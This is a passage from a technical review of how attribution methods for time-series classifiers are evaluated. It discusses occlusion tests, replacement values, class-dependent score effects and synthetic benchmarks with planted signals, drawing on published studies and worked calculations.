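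Wei and colleagues point this out and recommend using skewness and kurtosis only if the average is satisfactory. This rules out the second and third cases in the table but leaves a problem with the other two. The method whose drops all lie between 0.8 and 1 never fails, yet skewness and kurtosis both rate it below a method that fails completely on one series in ten. A doctor would find it more useful to know the share of recordings in which the map does no better than a random ranking.

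### Which results hold up across datasets

On the 20 public datasets, DeepSHAP did best for convolutional networks, and Shapley Value Sampling did best for Bi-LSTMs and Transformers, both on average and in the measures of spread. KernelShap had the lowest average scores on every dataset and architecture. On Bi-LSTMs and Transformers, the other four methods worked well on some datasets and poorly on others.

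This agrees with the smaller study, but the two studies share authors and use almost the same test, so it isn't independent confirmation. Wei and colleagues also rescale the scores so that the worst of the six methods gets 0 and the best gets 1, which hides how far each method is from a random ranking. They describe random-occlusion training as the solution to distribution shift but do not say whether they trained their own networks that way.

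The top of the ranking is less stable than the bottom. DeepLiftShap came fourth for the Transformer on the original synthetic data, but first for a Transformer on the four-channel version without added noise. Averaged over the clean data and three levels of added noise, Shapley Value Sampling was ahead again, with a rescaled score of 0.95 against DeepLiftShap's 0.84, but DeepLiftShap's score had a standard deviation of 0.25 across these cases. I would trust KernelShap's last place more than any method's first place.

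### Is the network's certainty behind the spread?

A very certain network can lose evidence without its output changing much, so a small drop doesn't always mean that the attribution map is bad. To examine this, Wei and colleagues retrained the Transformer for synthetic data with a second loss term that links the output to the distance from the class boundary. For example, if the two frequencies add up to 40, the target probability for the class "below 60" is 0.75, and if their sum is close to 60, it is about 0.5.

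The drops became more consistent, with more series near the top of the range, but the ranking of the methods did not change. Wei and colleagues conclude that their test ranks methods correctly regardless of how sensitive each series is.

That conclusion goes further than an experiment with one dataset and one architecture can support. The change to the loss function is also weaker than it looks. If p is the output for the correct class and t is the target, the loss for one series is

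−ln p + (p − t)²

Its slope is −1/p + 2(p − t), which is negative for every p below 1 because t is never below 0.5. So training still pushes every output towards 1, but less strongly near the boundary. The network learns to output 0.75 for a total of 40 only if it fails to fit the data.

The retrained network may also use its input differently, so the more consistent drops could reflect better maps, a different network or just less extreme outputs. To separate these causes, we could leave the network unchanged and measure the drop in the difference between the two classes' logits, which softmax can't compress when the network is very certain.

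### Does Shapley Value Sampling resemble the test too closely?

Shapley Value Sampling and the occlusion test both replace input values and measure how the output changes. Shapley Value Sampling's good scores might therefore show only that similar procedures give similar results.

In the extreme case, a method would search directly for the values whose replacement by noise lowers the output most. It would get an excellent score by construction, and the score would show only that the search had worked. If the network reacts strangely to noise in certain places, the method would mark those places as relevant and get a high score for doing so. Shapley Value Sampling is some way from this extreme because it uses the average series as its reference instead of noise, and it averages over many random orders, whereas the test hides values in a single order based on their ranking.

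In these results, resembling the test is neither sufficient nor necessary for a method to rank well. KernelShap also replaces values, but it comes last. GradientShap, which uses gradients, ties for first on one Transformer, and DeepLiftShap ranks first on the convolutional network for heart recordings.

The training may still give Shapley Value Sampling an advantage. Training on random gaps includes many series in which some values are real and others are not, and Shapley Value Sampling computes its relevances from such series. Integrated Gradients uses copies of the whole series faded part of the way from the sample to the reference, which the training did not include. Repeating the comparison with faded series added to the training would show how much of the difference between the two methods, if any, comes from the training.

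Whether the resemblance is a merit depends on the purpose of the attribution map. A hospital that wants to know how a diagnosis changes when part of a recording is missing has good reason to prefer a method that measures this directly. But there is less reason to prefer it when a researcher wants to know which features of a normal heartbeat the network responds to, because mixtures of two series are not normal heartbeats. That researcher also needs a second kind of evidence, such as the effect of small amplitude changes that keep the series realistic.

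Turbé and colleagues name Shapley Value Sampling as the most computationally demanding of the six methods. It runs the network 135,000 times for one heart recording. At an assumed 10,000 runs per second, that takes 13.5 seconds, or almost four hours for about 1,000 recordings. Integrated Gradients needs at most a few hundred evaluations per recording, although each also requires a gradient.

To reduce computation, Turbé and colleagues suggest Integrated Gradients for Bi-LSTMs, DeepLiftShap for convolutional networks, and either GradientShap or Integrated Gradients for Transformers. On the Transformer for heart recordings, this lowers the score from 0.62 to about 0.58. That loss seems acceptable when there are thousands of recordings to explain, and Shapley Value Sampling is still practical for the few that need a closer look.

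### Newer methods, older tests

Random-occlusion training has not become standard in papers that propose new attribution methods. *SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that assigns relevance to whole segments of a series. The method learns short characteristic patterns called shapelets, finds the segments that match them, and estimates a Shapley value for each segment. It hides a segment by replacing it with a straight line between the segment's ends, which avoids a jump.

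One occlusion test compared ShapeX with methods such as Integrated Gradients on 112 datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of time series. The test hides time steps, starting with those the method ranks least important, and tracks the classifier's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random member of a class above a random non-member. A good ranking should keep the AUROC high as more steps are hidden. ShapeX had the highest average AUROC at every amount of occlusion tested.

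Huang and colleagues say they tested more datasets than any earlier study of attribution methods for time series. But they trained the classifiers in the ordinary way, so the test doesn't deal with distribution shift. Hiding the lowest-ranked steps makes the problem worse, because the classifier is eventually given a series with only a few visible steps.

This could favour ShapeX even if its maps were no more faithful. ShapeX gives all time steps in a segment the same relevance, so the test tends to hide and keep long stretches, while a method that scores each time step separately can leave scattered gaps with many more edges. Huang and colleagues have some evidence that this is not the whole explanation. When they replaced the shapelet-based segments with equal-length segments on two datasets, the results got worse, even though equal-length segments also produce long stretches.

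In *AnchorMoE*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that provides its own attribution map. The classifier cuts a series into short patches and sums one contribution per patch to get its raw output for each class. The researchers used two measures to compare these contributions with eight attribution methods and a random ranking on seven datasets.

I(20) is the accuracy of an evaluator retrained on the top-ranked 20% of the time steps, with the rest masked. Gap is the accuracy lost by removing the most relevant steps first minus the accuracy lost by removing the least relevant first, with averages from the training data as replacement values. These are some of the results, including those for FIT, an attribution method that measures how each time step changes the predicted probabilities:

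| Dataset | Measure | Random | Integrated Gradients | FIT | AnchorMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterTrajectories | I(20) | 0.771 | 0.920 | 0.939 | 0.938 |
| CharacterTrajectories | Gap | 0.007 | 0.333 | 0.499 | 0.620 |
| Cricket | I(20) | 0.713 | 0.681 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Cricket | Gap | −0.008 | −0.007 | 0.131 | 0.186 |
| DuckDuckGeese | I(20) | 0.353 | 0.320 | 0.440 | 0.440 |
| DuckDuckGeese | Gap | −0.004 | −0.033 | 0.159 | 0.192 |

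I(20) retrains the evaluator on masked series, so it handles distribution shift in the same way as remove-and-retrain and has the same weaknesses. A random 20% of the steps also shows the rough shape of a smooth series, which helps explain why the random ranking beats Integrated Gradients on Cricket. Xie and colleagues conclude that I(20) alone cannot establish that a map is faithful.

Gap does not require retraining, but it also does nothing to prepare the classifier for the replaced steps. Subtracting the result for one order from the result for the other removes the loss they share, so the random ranking scores close to zero on most datasets. But this corrects for the distribution shift only if both orders produce similar gaps.

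AnchorMoE has the highest Gap on all seven datasets. This is useful evidence because contributions that add up exactly to the output can still misrepresent the effect of removing a patch. The classifier weights each patch relative to the others, so removing one changes the contributions of the rest.

In this study, the results for DeepLift are identical to those for gradient × input, to three decimal places, on both measures and all seven datasets. The two methods almost certainly produced the same maps, which can happen if the software fails to apply DeepLift's special rules for nonlinear layers. If that happened here, the comparison did not test DeepLift itself.

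## How replacement values and classes change the verdict

Even after we prepare a network for gaps, which attribution method ranks best can depend on what we put into the gaps and how we combine results from different classes. The way we combine them matters because equally good attribution maps can cause a large drop in one class and a small one in another.

### What each replacement value hides

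An ideal replacement value would remove all the information in the hidden values and add nothing of its own. The usual candidates for time series all fall short in some way:

| Replacement | What it leaves of the hidden values | Artefact it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or the overall mean | Nothing | Flat line with jumps at the ends |
| Average of all series at the same time step | Nothing | Resembles an average series, and so perhaps the most common class |
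| Mean of the preceding stretch | The local level | Flattened stretch |
| Independent noise | Nothing | Rough stretch that sometimes lands near the true values |
| Stretch from another sample | Nothing | Evidence for the other sample's class, and jumps at the ends |
| Straight line across the gap | The slope, and nearly everything if the gap is one step long | Few, because the ends match |

Filling a short gap with a straight line hides very little of the signal. In a smooth wave that repeats every 50 steps, a line across one removed step differs from the true value by less than 1% of the wave's amplitude. But if the gap covers the 25 steps of a half-wave, from one zero crossing to the next, the line erases the half-wave. Interpolation therefore favours compact maps. Zeros and noise can favour scattered maps if the network has not been trained to handle the edges of the gaps. ROAD, the image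 test described earlier, fills gaps with a noisy version of interpolation.

For the heart recordings, filling a gap with the average at each time step can have different effects depending on whether a recording shows right bundle branch block. The beats are aligned and most recordings don't show the block, so the average mostly resembles a beat without it. In a recording that shows the block, the filling removes evidence for the block and adds some evidence against it. In a recording without the block, it may change very little.

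Replacing a stretch with one from another patient's recording has a similar effect, but the results vary more. If the network treats the borrowed stretch as real signal and the diagnosis depends on that stretch, the output moves close to 0 or 1, depending on the donor. The test therefore needs many donors per recording.

We can match any of these replacements in training by filling the random gaps in the same way. The training data then includes the same kind of artefacts as the test, but the replacement still leaves just as much information behind. This also prepares the network only for the replacements used in training. If we want to test with both zeros and noise, we should choose one of the two at random to fill the gaps in each training series.

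### Different replacements, different winners

In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of replacement matters. They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on four public single-channel datasets without preparing them for gaps. They then tested five attribution methods with six kinds of replacement and with constants from −2 to 2.

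Their degradation score is the network's output under bottom-first occlusion minus its output under top-first occlusion, averaged over steps of 2% until half the series is hidden. Unlike Turbé and colleagues, they include time steps with negative relevance in both orders. A good map scores well above 0, and a random one scores about 0. These are the scores for InceptionTime on Wafer, a dataset of sensor recordings from chip production:

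| Attribution method | Noise | Zero | Mean of preceding stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.060 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.098 | 0.079 | 0.054 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.119 | 0.044 | 0.031 |
| GradientShap | 0.177 | 0.050 | 0.067 |
| Feature Occlusion | −0.204 | 0.278 | 0.058 |

Feature Occlusion, which hides parts of the series and records how the output changes, is by far the best method when the replacement values are zeros and by far the worst when they are noise. The network and the maps are the same in both columns. The noise matched each series in mean and standard deviation, so an unsuitable scale can't explain the reversal.

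On FordA and FordB, Feature Occlusion came first with both zeros and noise, so the reversal does not occur on every dataset. But testing Wafer with zeros alone would not have shown how sensitive the ranking was to the replacement value.

### The test without the preparation

Serramazza and colleagues re-examined InterpretTime, the test of Turbé and colleagues, on multichannel series. They left out random-occlusion training because it rules out classifiers that others have already trained and lowers the accuracy of classifiers that are not deep networks.

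They used four classifiers: ResNet, its variant dResNet, a Transformer called ConvTran, and MiniRocket, which applies fixed convolutional filters and trains only a linear classifier on their outputs. Their datasets were the heart recordings, a version of the synthetic data with two extra channels, accelerometer recordings of jumps, and video tracking of military presses, a weightlifting exercise.

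When N(0, 1) noise was the only replacement, the test could not rank the methods on the synthetic data. For ResNet, all nine methods had areas under the top-first curve between 0.367 and 0.380, and a random ranking scored 0.371. Scores for the other three classifiers also differed similarly little between methods.

The average drop approaches 0.5 whichever values a map selects, because every classifier assigned all the noisy series to the negative class. The positive series, which made up half of the test set, lost nearly all of their original probability, while the negative series lost almost nothing.

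Serramazza and colleagues count the flat ranking as a weakness of InterpretTime, but it is also a good argument for the training they omitted. On similar synthetic data, Turbé and colleagues' Transformer, which had this training, gave areas from 0.362 to 0.943. The architectures and the number of channels differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the flat ranking came from classifiers that lacked the training rather than from the scoring.

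Their own solution uses six replacements: zero, the overall mean, the mean at each time step, N(0, 1) noise, and noise matched either to the whole dataset or to each time step. They keep only the replacements that give a margin of at least 15% over the random ranking, and average the scores for those.

On the synthetic data, this removed all three kinds of noise. The scores for ResNet then ranged from 0.328 for KernelShap to 0.607 for Feature Ablation, which replaces one value at a time and records the change in output. The random ranking scored 0.321. The three remaining replacements agreed closely, with a standard deviation above 0.01 in only one case. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the waves probably average out across series, which would make all three replacements nearly zero.

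The 15% rule also selects replacements by their results. If we discard every replacement under which the methods look no better than chance, the methods will look better than chance under the rest. It would be safer to choose replacements beforehand, using checks with random masks that involve no attribution method.

The military press recordings show that even three kinds of noise can disagree. For ConvTran, with each channel divided into 15 chunks that share one relevance, the areas were:

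| Attribution method | N(0, 1) noise | Noise matched to each time step | Noise matched to the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.871 | 0.549 | 0.674 |
| Feature Ablation | 0.776 | 0.608 | 0.699 |
| Feature Permutation | 0.653 | 0.654 | 0.633 |
| KernelShap | 0.681 | 0.484 | 0.656 |
| Random | 0.522 | 0.289 | 0.565 |

A different method scores highest under each kind of noise. Averaged over the three columns, Shapley Value Sampling comes first with 0.698, 0.004 ahead of Feature Ablation. Without the last column, which Serramazza and colleagues excluded from their main comparison on this dataset, the lead grows to 0.018. The order of the top two therefore depends on which replacements are included in the average.

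The random ranking scores only 0.289 when the noise matches each time step, so this noise does the least damage when it replaces arbitrary values. This suggests it is the noise to trust, which makes sense because it has the mean and spread of real movements at each step. Serramazza and colleagues centred each channel but don't mention rescaling it, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 may be much larger or smaller than the movements.

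The shape of the gaps also seems to matter. On the synthetic data, the random ranking scored 0.321 for ResNet when every value had its own relevance, which scatters the gaps, but 0.172 when neighbouring values shared one, which makes the gaps longer. Scattered gaps leave more of a smooth wave recognizable, so if lost information caused the difference, the longer gaps should have scored higher. Unfamiliar edges are the likelier cause, although the two averages may come from different replacements. On the heart and military press recordings, the two random scores for ResNet were almost equal.

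Serramazza and colleagues also doubt that the heart recordings are a useful benchmark. A linear classifier that ignores the order of the time steps reached 94.9% accuracy on them, against 96.7% for ConvTran. It probably does so well because the beats are aligned, so each time step corresponds to the same part of the heartbeat in every recording. This makes the dataset a poor test of whether methods can explain temporal patterns, but a hospital would still need to know which values its own network uses.

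### Averaging over replacements and classifiers

The idea of combining replacements came from Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2023), in *Robust Explainer Recommendation for Time Series Classification*. Their framework, AMEE, also combines several classifiers, which they call referees. It works as follows:

1. Train several accurate classifiers on the original training data.
2. Take the attribution maps to be compared, which may explain different classifiers.
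3. Hide a growing share of each test series, starting with the values that the map ranks highest, and use several kinds of replacement.
4. Measure how much accuracy each referee loses.
5. Combine the losses over replacements and referees into one score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), called explanation power.

In an example of its output, three explanations score 0.90, 0.56 and 0.06, while a random map scores 0 and a map of the known informative parts scores 1. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the combined rankings agree better with the known informative parts than rankings from a single replacement or referee. They found that using several replacements is particularly useful on data that are hard to classify, because results there often depend more on the type of replacement.

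This procedure averages the distribution shift across replacements but doesn't reduce it. The referees train on intact series, so every occluded series falls outside their training distribution. Suppose this shift alone lowers accuracy by 10, 20, 20 and 30 percentage points under four replacements. The average still includes a 20-point loss unrelated to missing information. If the shift lowers accuracy more for scattered maps than for compact ones under all four replacements, the average keeps that bias.

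Averaging over replacements reduces errors that differ between them. If filling with zeros pushes a network's output toward class 1 and filling with noise pushes it toward class 2, the two errors partly cancel. Reducing the distribution shift itself would require training each referee on series with random gaps, filled with all the replacements used in the test.

The referee classifiers are also open to the same objection as remove-and-retrain, because they may use different values from the network that the map explains. Explanation power measures how informative the highlighted values are for classifiers in general. This suits Nguyen and colleagues, who want to recommend an explanation for a dataset, but it doesn't test whether the map is faithful to the network.

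### One class responds and the other does not

Averages over the test set can also hide large differences between classes. Baer and colleagues sampled 300 test series from each class and computed the degradation score separately by class. For InceptionTime on FordB, series from class 0 hardly responded to any replacement, so almost the whole score came from class 1.

To account for this, they subtract a penalty from the mean score:

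DS_c = DS − α × Δ

For two classes, Δ = ½ |DS₁ − DS₀|

DS is the mean degradation score, DS₀ and DS₁ are the means for the two classes, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For more than two classes, Δ is half the average difference over all pairs. Baer and colleagues use α = 1.

With two equally large classes and α = 1, the adjusted score is simply the lower of the two class means, because the average of two numbers minus half their difference is the smaller number. This lets us recover both class means from the published scores. For InceptionTime on FordA, with zeros as the replacement, they are:

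| Attribution method | Mean score | Adjusted score (lower class mean) | Higher class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | −0.096 | −0.197 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.173 | 0.000 | 0.346 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.051 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| GradientShap | 0.149 | 0.000 | 0.298 |
| Feature Occlusion | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |

All five methods have a mean close to zero on the same class. They are unlikely to all fail on that class, so the network probably responds very little to occlusion there, whichever map is used. The effect is also large on Wafer, where Feature Occlusion with zeros has class means of about 0.02 and 0.54. On ElectricDevices, which has seven classes, the penalty lowers the corresponding score from 0.269 to 0.162, but averaging over all pairs of classes may understate the differences.

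Baer and colleagues suspect that the networks associate certain replacement values with certain classes. If a network associates zeros with class 0, replacing steps of a class 0 series with zeros confirms the prediction, however important those steps were. This could also explain an older result that they cite: in most datasets, none of 16 replacements changed the predicted class of more than 60% of the samples. With two equally large classes, a replacement that pushes every series towards one class can change only about half of the predictions.

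The results with different constants support this suspicion. For InceptionTime on FordA, the lower class mean for Feature Occlusion is close to zero with constants of −0.5 and above, but −0.091 with a constant of −1. If the network processed all these constants as gaps, the means should be similar.

The penalty shows the problem but doesn't fix the comparison between methods. On FordA, it brings four of the five methods to within 0.002 of each other, although their scores in the responsive class range from 0.101 to 0.411. A perfect map would also get an adjusted score near zero. The separate class means are more useful, and Baer and colleagues also recommend reporting results by class. They suggest testing each series with several replacements that push the output towards different classes.

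### Class effects without distribution shift

The classes in FordA are almost equal in size, so unequal class sizes can't explain the results there. In other datasets, unequal class sizes can produce a class effect even if the network handles every gap perfectly.

Suppose that a network is well calibrated for any amount of occlusion, so that its output equals the true probability of the class given the visible values. With all the evidence hidden, this is the class's share of the training data, π. For a series with an initial probability p, the normalized score drop under full occlusion is

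S̃_full = (p − π)/p = 1 − π/p

In the heart recordings, 73% show no block and 27% do. (Serramazza and colleagues give the same two counts with the labels swapped, which would only exchange the classes.) With p = 0.95, the drops are

- no block: 1 − 0.73/0.95 = 0.23
- block: 1 − 0.27/0.95 = 0.72

The drop is three times as large for the rare class, although the network has lost all the evidence in both cases. Turbé and colleagues do not report their scores by class, so this ratio is derived rather than measured. The derivation assumes perfect calibration and complete loss of evidence.

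These values are also limits for partial occlusion, on average, as long as the hidden positions don't depend on the series. Let q be the output for class c after occlusion. Among all series with the same q, a fraction q belongs to class c, so the average output for members of the class is E[q²]/π. The average of q over all series is π, and the average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so

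E[q²]/π ≥ π²/π = π

A relevance map can exceed the limit because it determines which evidence is hidden. Turbé and colleagues' test hides only values with positive relevance, so evidence against the class stays visible and can push the output below π.

With p = 0.95 and both classes in their natural proportions, the average limit is 0.73 × 0.23 + 0.27 × 0.72 = 0.36. The published score for Shapley Value Sampling on the Transformer for heart recordings is higher, at 0.619. If that test included both classes in these proportions, the excess must come from evidence against the class, poor calibration or the noise itself.

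Unequal limits can reverse a comparison between methods. Suppose method A achieves the full possible drop for recordings without the block and half of it for recordings with the block, while method B does the opposite. Method B then scores higher overall, 0.28 against 0.27, although it does worse for the 73% of patients without the block.

Class effects can also arise with equally large classes. Suppose half the series contain a bump at one of nine places and the other half contain none. If the test hides the bump, the input to an ideal network has eight empty places, which happens for every series without a bump but for only one in nine with a bump. The predicted probability of a bump therefore drops from 1 to (1/9)/(1/9 + 1) = 0.1. In a series without a bump, hiding any one place lowers the probability of "no bump" only from 1 to 0.9.

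Occlusion can hide a pattern more easily than the absence of one, because the evidence for absence is spread over the whole series. This may contribute to the results on FordA, where the task is to detect an anomaly. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) also found class effects in synthetic data with balanced classes and noise that matched the background (*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*).

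### Correcting for the class

The simplest remedy is to report the curves and areas separately for each class, along with those of a random ranking. A method that beats the others in both classes is better however the classes are weighted. If two methods each win in one class, the user has to decide which class matters more. A hospital may care most about explaining positive diagnoses, even though they are rarer.

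Balancing the training data makes the limits equal. If both classes have the same number of training series or the same total training weight, the output under full occlusion should be 0.5, and the largest average drop from 0.95 is 0.47 for both. But the network then gives probabilities for a population in which half of the patients have the block. We can restore the real proportions by multiplying the odds of the block by 0.27/0.73, which turns an output of 0.5 into 0.27. Balancing only the test set gives the classes equal weight in the average but leaves their limits unequal.

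If we don't want to change the training data, we can divide each drop by the drop under full occlusion:

relative drop = (S(X) − S(X̄)) / (S(X) − S_noise)

S_noise is the network's average output for the same class over many series made entirely of replacement values. It doesn't depend on the attribution map, whereas the adjusted drop of Turbé and colleagues divides by the effect of hiding the points to which the map gives positive values.

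Suppose occlusion lowers the output from 0.95 to 0.84 for a recording without the block and from 0.95 to 0.61 for one with it. The normalized score drops are 0.12 and 0.36, but the relative drop is 0.5 for both. In the comparison of methods A and B, the relative drops average 0.87 for A and 0.64 for B, so A, which does better for most patients, now wins.

The denominator is close to zero when the network's original output barely exceeds the class share. For a recording without the block and an output of 0.75, it is only 0.02. We should therefore average over the series before dividing, as with the adjusted drop, but here within each class.

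This correction also requires a prepared network. For the classifiers that assigned every noisy series to the negative class, the denominator would be near zero for negative series and near one for positive ones. Dividing by it would adjust the scores for the network's misclassification of noise rather than for how much evidence the test can remove.

Measuring the drop in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), reduces the class effect but doesn't remove it. When the output starts at 0.95, full occlusion lowers the log-odds by 1.9 for recordings without the block and by 3.9 for those with it. The ratio between the two classes' drops falls from about three to about two, so separate results for each class are still necessary.

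## Using synthetic series whose informative parts are known

Which attribution method scores best can depend on the replacement value or the class. Researchers can't tell from real recordings which ranking is right, because nobody knows exactly which time steps contain the information that identifies the class. They therefore also generate synthetic series by adding a class-dependent signal to a random background and recording where they put it.

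If the background of a synthetic series is noise, more of the same noise is a natural replacement for occluded values, so occlusion may cause little distribution shift even without special training. Because we know where the signal was planted, we can also check an attribution map against those positions and compare the result with that of the occlusion test. But this comparison only makes sense if the network uses the planted signal.

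### Filling the gaps with background

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) uses 70 synthetic datasets, which combine seven kinds of background with ten layouts of the planted signal. Each sample has 50 channels and 50 time steps, or 2,500 values. In most layouts, 1 is added to every value in a marked area for one class and subtracted for the other. In the Middle Box layout, the marked area is a fixed block containing more than 35% of the values. In Moving Box, the block's position changes from sample to sample. Other layouts mark less than 10% of the values, or only a few channels or a few time steps.

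To test a map, they replaced the top-ranked values with draws from the original background and measured the network's accuracy. They first replaced the values that together held 10% of the total relevance, then 20%, and so on. They set these steps by share of relevance rather than by number of values because relevance fell so steeply with rank that even values with neighbouring ranks could differ a lot.

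Ismail and colleagues say this replacement keeps the test data in the same distribution as the training data. That is true of single values when the background is independent noise, but not of whole series. In Middle Box, every training series has the shift across the entire block, so a series with half of the block replaced is unlike any the network was trained on. This may do little harm, because a network that adds up the values just gets a smaller total.

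Backgrounds in which each value depends on earlier ones are more of a problem. For example, if each value is 0.9 times the previous value plus new noise with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between neighbouring values has a standard deviation of about 1.0. If we replace a single step with an independent draw from the same background, the new value is still typical of the background, but the standard deviation of its difference from each neighbour rises to about 3.2.

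We could remove the remaining shift by leaving the planted signal out of some training series and giving those series random labels. A series with its signal hidden would then resemble series the network was trained on, for which it would have learned to output 0.5.

### What the known positions showed

Ismail and colleagues compared ten attribution methods on an LSTM, an LSTM with attention to earlier inputs, a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a Transformer, and reported results only for networks with more than 95% accuracy. They scored each map by weighted precision and recall:

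precision = (relevance of hidden informative values) / (relevance of all hidden values)

recall = (relevance of hidden informative values) / (relevance of all informative values)

They computed both at each level of occlusion and took the areas under the curves. The area under the recall curve is of little use, because it doesn't separate a random ranking from a map with all its relevance inside the block. When the test has hidden a share d of the relevance, recall is about d for the random ranking and d for the map, so both get an area of about 0.5.

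Precision is more useful. These are some of the results for the TCN, where a lower accuracy area means that accuracy fell faster:

| Attribution method | Middle Box, precision | Middle Box, accuracy area | Moving Box, precision | Moving Box, accuracy area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.328 | 64.9 | 0.229 | 95.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 64.0 | 0.247 | 92.9 |
| DeepLiftShap | 0.344 | 68.3 | 0.288 | 94.1 |
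| Gradients with two-step rescaling | 0.381 | 62.2 | 0.326 | 84.0 |

In both layouts, more than 35% of the values are informative, so a random ranking should have a precision of at least 0.35. The first three methods are at or below that level, although the exact chance level for the area under the curve depends on how Ismail and colleagues integrated it.

In both layouts, accuracy fell faster for SmoothGrad than for DeepLiftShap, but SmoothGrad had lower precision. Ismail and colleagues saw this in most of their experiments and concluded that a steep fall in accuracy does not show that a method has found the right values. They also found that the architecture affected precision and recall more than the attribution method did. On the LSTM, no method was clearly better than a random ranking.

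The methods usually found the right time steps but gave high relevance to nearly every channel at those steps. Maps were much better when a network treated the series as an image, or when the TCN received all the channels joined into one long channel. Ismail and colleagues do not determine why. Spreading relevance across channels can't explain the result on the heart recordings, where the Shapley map concentrated on one of the twelve leads.

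Their remedy, two-step rescaling, separates time from channels and works with any attribution method:

1. Set all channels at one time step to zero, recompute the map, and add up the absolute changes in relevance. Repeat for every time step to get a time score for each.
2. At the time steps with high scores, set one channel at a time to zero and add up the changes in the same way to get a channel score.
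3. Multiply the two scores.

The rescaling raised precision in both layouts, but precision on Moving Box still did not exceed 0.35. The rescaling also takes a lot of computation. With 50 time steps and 50 channels, it requires 300 maps per sample if the second stage covers a tenth of the time steps, and 2,550 if it covers them all.

### The network may use a different signal

Turbé and colleagues object that the signal in these datasets is a static shift, so a network can classify a series by its average without learning anything about time. Such a network would do just as well on the version of Middle Box with independent noise if we shuffled the time steps. They also object to the assumption that a network uses all of the planted signal and nothing else.

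With independent noise, the average of n values from the block has a mean of +1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 1/√n. Three values are enough for 95.8% accuracy and nine for 99.9%, but the block has at least 875 values. One network could use nine of them while another averages the whole block, and both would pass the 95% threshold. A map that highlights the whole block would be right for the second network and wrong for the first, but would get the same precision for both.

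The size of the block also explains why accuracy can be slow to fall. A network that adds up all 875 values would still classify 99.8% of the series correctly after we replaced a random 90% of those values with background.

A network can also classify more accurately by using values outside the block. For example, if the shift starts at step 11 in the background with memory, the value at step 11 alone identifies the class only 67% of the time, because the background varies so much. Subtracting 0.9 times the value at step 10 removes most of the background and raises the accuracy to 84%. A good network should therefore use step 10, but any relevance assigned to that step is an error according to the recorded positions.

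When the background is independent noise, values outside the block contain no information about the class, so low precision suggests a bad map or an overfitted network. Precision is therefore easier to trust on this background than on the backgrounds with memory.

This seems to happen in the synthetic data of Xie and colleagues, who built the AnchorMoE classifier. Their series have four channels of 128 steps, with one or two short patterns that identify the class. In two of their four datasets, they also added a weak class-dependent offset to the whole last channel but did not mark it as informative. Plain gradients scored below a random ranking on these two datasets (0.148 against 0.199, and 0.317 against 0.389 for the area under the precision-recall curve) and above it on the other two.

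A weak offset can be a strong clue because it lasts so long. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.18, but averaging over 128 steps reduces that to 0.016. If the offset differed by 0.1 between two classes, the average would separate them almost perfectly. The networks may well have used the offset, and if they did, a faithful map would have scored badly.

The same problem affects real data marked by experts. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, argue that even if a map overlaps better with a lesion in a medical image, this does not show that the classifier relies more on clinically relevant evidence.

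### A dataset that requires two frequencies

Turbé and colleagues designed their synthetic data to rule out the static shortcut. Each sample represents one second, recorded in six channels of 500 steps. They generated it as follows:

1. Fill every channel with a slow sine wave that completes 2 to 5 cycles per second and has an amplitude of 0.5.
2. Choose two channels at random. In each, add a faster sine wave that lasts 100 steps and starts at a random time. Draw its frequency from the whole numbers between 10 and 50.
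3. In each of the other four channels, add a square wave with a probability of one half, also with a frequency between 10 and 50.
4. Assign class 1 if the frequencies of the two added sine waves sum to at least 60, and class 0 otherwise.

A channel's average contains almost no information about these frequencies, and the random positions prevent a network from relying on the same part of every series. The network must also ignore the square waves. A network that used only one of the two sine waves could reach at most 75% accuracy. All three of Turbé and colleagues' networks scored well above that, so they must have used both waves in many samples.

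But they did not need all 100 steps of each wave. One cycle lasts between 10 and 50 steps, so every wave contains at least two. In theory even less is enough, because neighbouring values of a sine wave without noise satisfy

x_{t+1} + x_{t−1} = 2 cos(2πf Δt) x_t

where f is the frequency and Δt is the time between steps, here 0.002 seconds. Three neighbouring values therefore determine the frequency unless the middle one is zero, and the slow background raises the number only slightly. A real network is unlikely to solve this equation, but it could estimate the frequency from the steepness of the wave, which is greatest where the wave crosses its midline. A faithful map might then highlight only a few steps per cycle.

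Even training with random occlusion doesn't guarantee that the networks use every step. We know from the data that relevance on a square wave is suspicious and that both sine waves should have some, but we don't know how it should be distributed within them. Turbé and colleagues scored the methods on these data by occlusion, which doesn't require assuming that every planted step matters.

### Where occlusion and known positions disagree

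Baer and colleagues found that occlusion scores on real data can differ greatly between classes. To find out why, they generated eight datasets, each with two equally common classes. Each series has 150 steps of independent noise and one planted pattern at a random position: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. In four datasets, the pattern lasts 60 steps and has an amplitude of 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1. In the other four, the amplitude is always 2, but the pattern lasts 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1.

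They trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on 1,000 series per dataset, without random occlusion. Accuracy was at least 90%, except for InceptionTime on pulses of different amplitude, where it was 72%. They explained the predictions with gradients, Integrated Gradients and Feature Occlusion, and scored each attribution map in two ways.

The occlusion score was the degradation score from their earlier study. They hid as many steps as the planted pattern had, using either zeros or N(0, 1) noise. For the overlap with the known positions, they used the area under the precision-recall curve, adjusted for the share p of the series that the pattern covers:

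overlap score = (area − p) / (1 − p)

This is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

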